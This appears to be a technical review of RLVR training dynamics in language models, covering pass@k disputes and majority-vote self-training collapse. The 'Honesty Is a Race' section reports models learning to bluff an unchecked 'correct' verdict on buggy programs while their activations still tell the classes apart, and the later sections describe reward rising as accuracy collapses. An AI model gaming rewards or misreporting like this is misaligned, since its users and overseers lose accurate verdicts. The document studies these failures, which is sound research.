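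Progress on easier problems can also help with harder ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by the number of steps a solution takes. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 0.8 raises overall success to 11%. Practice on short, solvable problems could therefore make long ones solvable too.

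Researchers disagree about how far such transfer goes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do, while standard RLVR gets no successful example to reinforce on the problems that matter most. *POPE* (2026) reports that curricula over easy problems, entropy bonuses and pass@k training all fail on hard problems, and attributes part of this failure to ray interference. It instead gives the model the beginning of a correct solution during training, so the model finds right answers often enough to learn from them. Some of what it learns carries over to problems without the hint.

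The case for widening also includes ProRL, a method of prolonged training that uses an explicit KL penalty and periodic resets. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this evidence and describes ProRL as finding solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model was weak. ProRL's success makes it harder to dismiss KL penalties altogether, although the penalty was only one of several differences from standard training. The same review cites work on theorem proving in which extra rewards for unlikely correct proofs widened the range of theorems a model could prove.

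### Objections to pass@k

Part of the dispute is about the measure. Pass@k usually checks only the final answer, and with enough attempts a model can get that right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly would solve 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each, and guesses informed by the question would do better. Training that replaces lucky guesses with sound reasoning could therefore lower pass@256 on some problems. Tu and colleagues note that a stricter measure, which also requires a valid chain of reasoning, often shows larger gains from RLVR.

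Luck also affects which problems count as solvable. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 can move between unsolvable and solvable without any change in the model.

Other objections make RLVR look worse. Some comparisons give the trained model more attempts than the base model, and several well-known gains shrink or disappear when both get the same number. Benchmark problems may also have appeared in the base model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. When Chen and colleagues accepted a right answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark, so short training partly teaches the model how to present an answer.

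None of this easily explains why pass@256 would fall within a single run, under the same scoring, while pass@1 stays level. The decline is probably real for standard GRPO on models of this size. But it depends on the training recipe and isn't evidence of a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

### When one verdict pays without a check

Interference can do more lasting damage when the reward treats two answers unequally. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether short programs were correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input on which the program failed, and it earned a reward r if a check confirmed the failure. A model that answered "correct" earned a reward b without any check, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. A model that bluffed by calling a buggy program correct therefore always earned b.

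Suppose the model gets a reward r for finding a valid failing input in a buggy program, and succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts. An attempt then gets an average reward of pr, while the bluff gets b. In a group of samples that contains both, GRPO favours the attempt only if pr is greater than b. At p = 0.735, the rate for one of the paper's code models, r must exceed about 1.36 times b.

The correct programs complicate this, because "correct" is the right answer there and training on them raises its probability on buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, approximately, a step makes the model more honest on buggy programs only if

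pr/b > 1 + κ,

where p is now an average that gives more weight to programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The term κ is the push from the correct programs relative to the push from the buggy ones, multiplied by how strongly an update on one class moves the verdict on the other. They measured this last factor on a logic task, where a model has to decide whether a statement follows from given rules and the unchecked verdict is "derivable". It was 1.03, so an update moved the verdict on both classes by nearly the same amount, as a change to a shared output bias would.

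The two thresholds affect different stages of training. κ is large at first and shrinks as the model settles the inputs where the unchecked verdict is right. A run with pr/b between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore get worse and then recover. On the logic task, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 started 99% honest, fell to between 84% and 94%, and recovered to between 94% and 98%.

Below a ratio of 1, the model can end up getting nearly every input wrong in the class that needs the checked verdict. At the ratios where every run collapsed, at most 3% of the model's verdicts on that class were still honest. Across seven settings, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. The settings included two code models and a test of whether a model would attempt school mathematics or answer "I don't know".

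When the ratio is just below 1, the outcome depends on whether the model improves soon enough. Four runs on the logic task at a ratio of 0.95 first lost most of their honest answers. Practice then made the remaining attempts more reliable, until attempting brought more reward than bluffing, and all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the experiment but rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start. Better attempts then brought no extra reward, and all four runs collapsed.

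Raising r far enough moves the errors to the other class. At a ratio of 3, the two code models identified 93% and 87% of buggy programs but called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. With the correct programs removed from training, one model quickly learned to report bugs, and by step 30 it called every correct program buggy. The correct programs had slowed progress on the buggy ones, but they were also the only thing keeping the shared verdict from shifting toward "buggy".

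The code results come from one run per setting, and all the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters. The logic task gives the clearest evidence of what happens inside a collapsed model. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear classifier to separate derivable statements from underivable ones using the model's internal activations. After collapse, the model gave the same answer for both classes, but its activations still distinguished them. The same classifier scored a random derivable statement above a random underivable one between 92% and 99% of the time, although the scores of most underivable statements had moved to the "derivable" side of the original cutoff.

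## Learning from majority votes: how every problem ends with the same answer

An automatic check usually needs a trusted answer for every training problem. When no such answers exist, researchers can have the model label the problems itself by majority vote. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, and the most common one is treated as correct. Samples that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. A policy gradient then raises the probability of the rewarded samples. This often works well at first, but training can end with a model that gives the same answer to every problem.

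### How the reward rises while accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using its own majority votes as labels. Early in training, its accuracy on held-out competition problems rose about as fast as when the labels were the true answers, and it peaked at about twice the base model's accuracy. When the model was trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent tokens and the answer 1.

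The text before the answer can also stay coherent. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions. It improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, and by step 846 it was ending its solutions with the answer 0. On a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then wrote 0. All its samples gave the answer 0, so the reward was 1.

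Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving every problem the same answer is optimal under the reward, which measures only agreement. But a model also earns the full reward if it gives each problem its own consistent answer, right or wrong, so it could still answer most problems correctly. The reward alone therefore can't explain why training ends with one answer for every problem.

### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

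A majority vote tends to return the answer that the model already favours. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability 0.4. The right answer wins the vote 35% of the time with 3 samples, 21% with 15 and about 2% with 101. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for any problem with two possible answers, more samples make the vote steadier but can't correct a wrong majority.

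*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on a problem makes the model certain of its first majority answer, assuming that the majority answer never changes. But when every problem ends with the same answer, the majority must have changed on all the problems that started with a different one, so the theorem doesn't cover this collapse.

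Training on majority votes improves accuracy on problems outside the training set, which is puzzling if votes only strengthen existing preferences. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by how updates combine. The paper compares the update from majority votes with the update from true labels, using the same sampled answers from five language models. After correction for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction to within measurement error on all five models.

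Wrong labels did little damage because their effects mostly cancelled. If the errors on different problems are unrelated, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful parts of the updates share a direction and add up in proportion to that number. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and a first-order estimate found that the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

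Errors that share a direction don't cancel. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, the update kept its direction, with a corrected cosine of 1.01 to the original. When they instead flipped 20% based on answer length, the cosine fell to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way brought it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

The errors from real majority votes were also slightly related across training steps, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for updates from true labels. Wilson and colleagues followed training for only about 20 steps, too few to show whether this small shared error eventually dominates.

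### Larger training sets fail

He et al. found that collapse depends on the number of training problems. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on random subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, and training collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32.

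Every run had the same total amount of training, so the model trained on each problem fewer times when there were more problems. It trained on each one 600 times with 32 problems, about 38 times with 512, and only once or twice with 16,384. In every run, each step still updated the parameters that affect all the problems.

He et al. suggest that a small dataset causes only local overfitting. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half as large as with 512 problems. They also trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were right, so the model had total error on its training problems. But it had not collapsed to giving every problem the same answer, and its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems had improved.

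### One problem hardens towards its current majority

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) explains the effect of dataset size with a simple model. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The probability of + is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the problem's logit. The model draws three answers, rewards those that match the majority, and updates z with the basic policy gradient.

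There are four possible outcomes of the vote.

| Samples | Probability | Update to z |
|---|---|---|
| Three + | p³ | 1 − p |
| Two +, one − | 3p²(1 − p) | (2/3)(1 − p) |
| One +, two − | 3p(1 − p)² | −(2/3)p |
| Three − | (1 − p)³ | −p |

Multiplying each update by its probability gives the average update, or drift. The two split votes contribute 2p²(1 − p)² and −2p²(1 − p)², which cancel. The unanimous votes leave

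F(z) = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Unanimous groups produce no update in GRPO, so it learns only from split votes. Its average update is still exactly √2 times F, so it follows the same path at a different speed.

If + is the right answer, training on true labels would give a drift of p(1 − p), which is always positive. Training on the majority vote multiplies this drift by 2p − 1. Errors in an automatic check scale the average update in the same way, so a majority vote is like a faulty check whose quality depends on the model's current answer. It pushes the model toward the right answer when that answer is in the majority and away from it when it is in the minority.

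At p = 0.6, the drift is 0.048, so + becomes more likely. At p = 0.4, it is −0.048, so − becomes more likely. The drift is strongest at p = 0.79, where it is 0.096, and shrinks as the model becomes certain. A model trained on one problem alone therefore grows more certain of its current majority answer and stays there.

### Many problems with one shared direction

Ding then connects N problems through a single shared parameter v:

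z_i = u_i + λv.

Here u_i is specific to problem i, and λ measures how strongly v affects every problem. In a language model, v could represent anything that moves all the answers the same way, such as an output bias or a preference for a particular number.

Each problem supplies 1/N of the training signal, so its own parameter u_i receives only that share. The shared parameter receives the signal from all the problems. On average, each logit therefore changes at the rate

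dz_i/dt = η[F(z_i)/N + λ²⟨F⟩],

where η is the step size and ⟨F⟩ is the average drift over all the problems. With λ = 0.1, an update on one problem moves every other problem's logit by a hundredth as much as it moves u_i. If there are 500 problems and their updates all point the same way, these small effects add up to five times the effect of a problem's own updates.

At first, the problems' drifts don't all point the same way. Suppose half the problems start with a logit of 0.5 and the other half with −0.5. Without sampling noise, their drifts would cancel, so v would stay at zero and each problem would harden separately. But the samples are random, so v soon moves a little in one direction.

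Suppose this moves every logit up by 0.1. The problems that lean towards + now have a logit of 0.6 and a drift of +0.067. Those that lean towards − have a logit of −0.4 and a drift of −0.047. The two drifts no longer cancel, and their average pushes v further up, which makes the imbalance worse.

This feedback stops once the model is certain enough of its majority answers. With starting logits of 2 and −2, the same shift gives drifts of +0.076 and −0.084, so the average drift pushes v back down. The change happens at the logit where the drift is strongest, ln(2 + √3) or about 1.32, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.79. A small shared shift grows when the majority answers have probabilities below this value and shrinks when they are above it.

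### The critical number of problems

Whether training collapses depends on how much a shared shift grows before the problems become certain. Let a be the size of the logits in the balanced population and w the shared shift, which starts out small. To first order in w, the average drift is F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F. For large N, the two quantities change at the rates

da/dt = ηF(a)/N and dw/dt = ηλ²F′(a)w.

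More problems slow the hardening but not the growth of the shared shift. Dividing the second rate by the first eliminates time:

d(ln w)/da = λ²N F′(a)/F(a).

The shift grows until a reaches 1.32, where F has its maximum F* = 0.0962. Integrating up to that point gives the total growth in ln w,

Λ = λ²N ln[F*/F(a)],

where a is now the starting logit. Training collapses if Λ exceeds a critical value Λ_c, which depends on how large the random shift was to begin with. The critical number of problems is then

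N_c = Λ_c / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

Ding estimated from simulations that Λ_c is about 2.6, so the initial shift must grow roughly 13-fold. With a coupling of λ = 0.1 and an initial logit of 0.5, F(a) is 0.0576 and ln[F*/F(a)] is 0.514. The formula gives

N_c = 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 506.

Simulations with these settings gave a fitted value of 536. The agreement is close partly because Ding estimated Λ_c from a set of simulations that included these. Changing the initial logit while keeping Λ_c the same is a more informative test.

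| Initial logit | Initial probability of the majority answer | N_c from the formula | N_c in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 158 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 506 | 536 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 10,100 | 8,740 |

The formula matches the simulations well over this range. Reducing the coupling from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the critical number from 60 to 5,750, an increase of about 96-fold, compared with the 64-fold expected from 1/λ² alone. Ding attributes the rest of the increase to the smaller random shift that a weaker coupling produces at the start. Near the critical number, whether a run collapses depends on chance, and the outcome is usually settled within the first hundred passes through the data.

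Switching from the basic policy gradient to GRPO barely changed the critical number, which was 548 with GRPO. Increasing GRPO's group size from 3 samples to 16 raised it to 1,557. With the Adam optimiser, collapse took about nine times as many problems at the same coupling. Populations with initial logits of 1.4 or more never collapsed, even with 16,384 problems.

These results fit several observations on language models. He and colleagues found that base models started with more varied outputs than fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner. Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse for three passes through the data by training only on the third of DAPO where the model's samples agreed most often. That subset had about 5,800 problems, still more than ten times as many as the smallest set on which He and colleagues' model failed.

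Shafayat and colleagues also avoided collapse by taking all the votes from the original model and keeping those labels fixed. This breaks the feedback in Ding's model because a shared shift can no longer change the labels. But fixed labels can become less useful as training continues. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but contributed much less of the update that true labels would have given.

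Ding's critical number of about 500 is close to the range where He and colleagues saw training fail. This match is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose the coupling of 0.1 rather than measuring it in a language model.

### Total error on the class that loses

In Ding's simulations, the model's initial majority answer was right on 80% of the problems. Below the critical number, the model's answers to each problem became concentrated on that problem's own majority answer, so accuracy stayed close to 80%. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 but accuracy fell to 50%.

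If + wins, the model has total error on the problems whose right answer is −. It started out right on most of those problems too, and could have stayed right. Neither class was rare, and sampling noise alone determined which one lost. With more possible answers, the model ends with total error on every class except one, so accuracy falls to one third with three equally common answers and to one sixth with six.

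The failure lasts because the training signal reverses under majority votes. With correct rewards, solved problems can hold back unsolved ones for a long time, but training on the unsolved ones still pushes them towards the right answer. With majority votes, this push ends for a − problem as soon as the shared shift raises its probability of + above one half. The model's votes then favour +, and the problem's own updates make the wrong answer more likely.

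### A small network with and without a shared direction

To test the theory in a real network, Ding trained a small Transformer to compare sums. Each input had six digits, and the right answer was + if the first three added up to more than the last three. Ding first trained the network briefly on true labels, until it was 82% to 92% accurate, and then on majority votes alone, with three samples per problem and up to 2,048 problems.

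An ordinary version of the network often collapsed, and its accuracy fell to 50%. After 90 steps of labelled training, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more. Making the starting model less certain, by sampling at a higher temperature, also made collapse more common. Across all dataset sizes, 29 of 42 runs collapsed at temperature 1 and 37 of 42 at temperature 3.

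Ding then removed the shared direction. A second version of the network processed each input twice, once as given and once with the two halves swapped, and used the difference between the two outputs as its logit:

z(x) = h(x) − h(x̄).

Here h is the original output and x̄ is the input with its halves swapped. A change that raises h equally for every input cancels out. This antisymmetric network did not collapse in any of 168 runs, including those that started with very uncertain answers.

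This result alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The network can't give the same answer to every possible input, because swapping the halves of an input always reverses its answer. As a better test, Ding restored the shared direction by adding an output bias to the antisymmetric network and varied the bias's strength. At a strength of 1, an update on one problem moves that problem's logit through the rest of the network as much as it moves every other problem's logit through the bias.

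| Strength of the shared bias | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 | 167 of 168 |
| 3 | 168 of 168 |

The architecture, task and reward were otherwise the same, so the shared direction must have caused these collapses.

### How well the starting network predicts collapse

Ding also tried to use measurements made before training on votes to predict which runs would collapse. Gradients show how strongly an update on one problem moves the logits of the others. Part of this effect pushes all the answers the same way, as v does. Another part protects against collapse by making the model more certain of its current answer to each problem. In the simple model, a strong enough protective effect prevented collapse for every number of problems Ding tried, up to 32,768.

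The predictor simulated the simple model using the network's measured couplings and initial logits. Ding tested it on 154 combinations of network, settings and dataset size, with six runs for each. For 71% of the combinations, it correctly predicted whether most of the runs would collapse, but always predicting collapse would have been correct for 73%.

The predictor was better at ranking the runs by risk. In pairs of one run that collapsed and one that didn't, it gave the collapsed run the higher risk 87% of the time. Much of this came from correctly rating the antisymmetric network without a bias as safe. In 43 of its 44 misses, it predicted stability but the network collapsed.

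The theory's prediction failed most clearly for the ordinary network after 120 steps of labelled training, sampled at temperature 1. The network's initial answers were so certain that the theory predicted a shared shift would barely grow, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

The couplings change during training, which is part of the problem. In one antisymmetric network with a weak bias, the measure of the protective effect fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in a single pass through the data, while the shared coupling only halved. This doesn't explain the 17 collapses, since the couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks. Ding suggests that other shared directions and, when there were few problems, chance imbalances in the initial answers may have contributed. The theory explains how a shared direction can cause collapse, but measuring a network before training can't establish that it won't collapse.

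### Balancing the answers does not save accuracy

One way to try to stop a single answer from taking over every problem is to reward a balance of answers across problems. Ding adds a marginal-entropy bonus, βH(p̄), where p̄ is the average probability of + over the batch and H(p̄) is the entropy of a choice with that probability. The bonus is highest when the answers are evenly split across the batch, even if the model is certain of each one.

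It adds the following push to the logit of problem i:

β ln[(1 − p̄)/p̄] p_i(1 − p_i).

This is zero when p̄ is one half. When + becomes too common, the push is negative, and it is strongest on the problems where the model is least certain. Near a balanced state, the shared shift grows only if

F′(a) > 4β[p(1 − p)]².

At a = 0, the left side is 1/8 and the right side is β/4, so the shift stops growing at β = 0.5. That weight is also enough to stop the growth at every other starting logit.

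In the simple model, no simulation with the bonus collapsed when β was at least 0.5, with up to 8,192 problems. Accuracy stayed at about 78% when the initial logits were 0.5. The final outputs were as peaky as those from smaller runs without the bonus that hadn't collapsed. Peaky outputs therefore did no harm on the problems where the model had started out right.

The bonus also balanced the answers in the Transformer. Ding tested it on the ordinary network after 90 steps of labelled training, at temperature 2. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs collapsed to one answer. At β = 0.25, 2 of 8 collapsed, and at β = 0.5 or above, none of 24 did. But accuracy still fell from 82% to about 50%, no better than in the runs that collapsed.

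The networks with the bonus became nearly certain of their answers, with an average logit of about 7, or a probability of 0.999. They had learned to label about half the inputs + and half − by an arbitrary rule. None of the simple features that Ding checked matched this rule on more than 58% of inputs.

The simple model has only one shared direction, but a real network has many. Some push one group of problems towards + and another towards −, which leaves the overall balance unchanged. In this network, the direction that moved every answer the same way was the strongest, about three times as strong as the next. Ding argues that once the bonus held back the strongest direction, another grew in its place. A complete remedy would have to hold back every strong shared direction that doesn't support the model's current answers.

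By balancing the answers, the bonus changed which inputs the model got wrong, but not how many. With two equally common classes, an even split of answers and 50% accuracy, the model must be wrong on about half of each class rather than all of one class. A dominant output therefore explains why the errors in the collapsed runs all fell on one class, but not why there were so many.

Certainty about individual answers explains the errors even less, because the successful simulations also ended with peaky outputs. The errors arose earlier, while the model was still undecided and shared updates could change the majority answer on many problems at once. In Ding's simple model, majority answers that start with a probability above 0.79 resist these shared updates, so early peakiness preserves them whether they are right or wrong.
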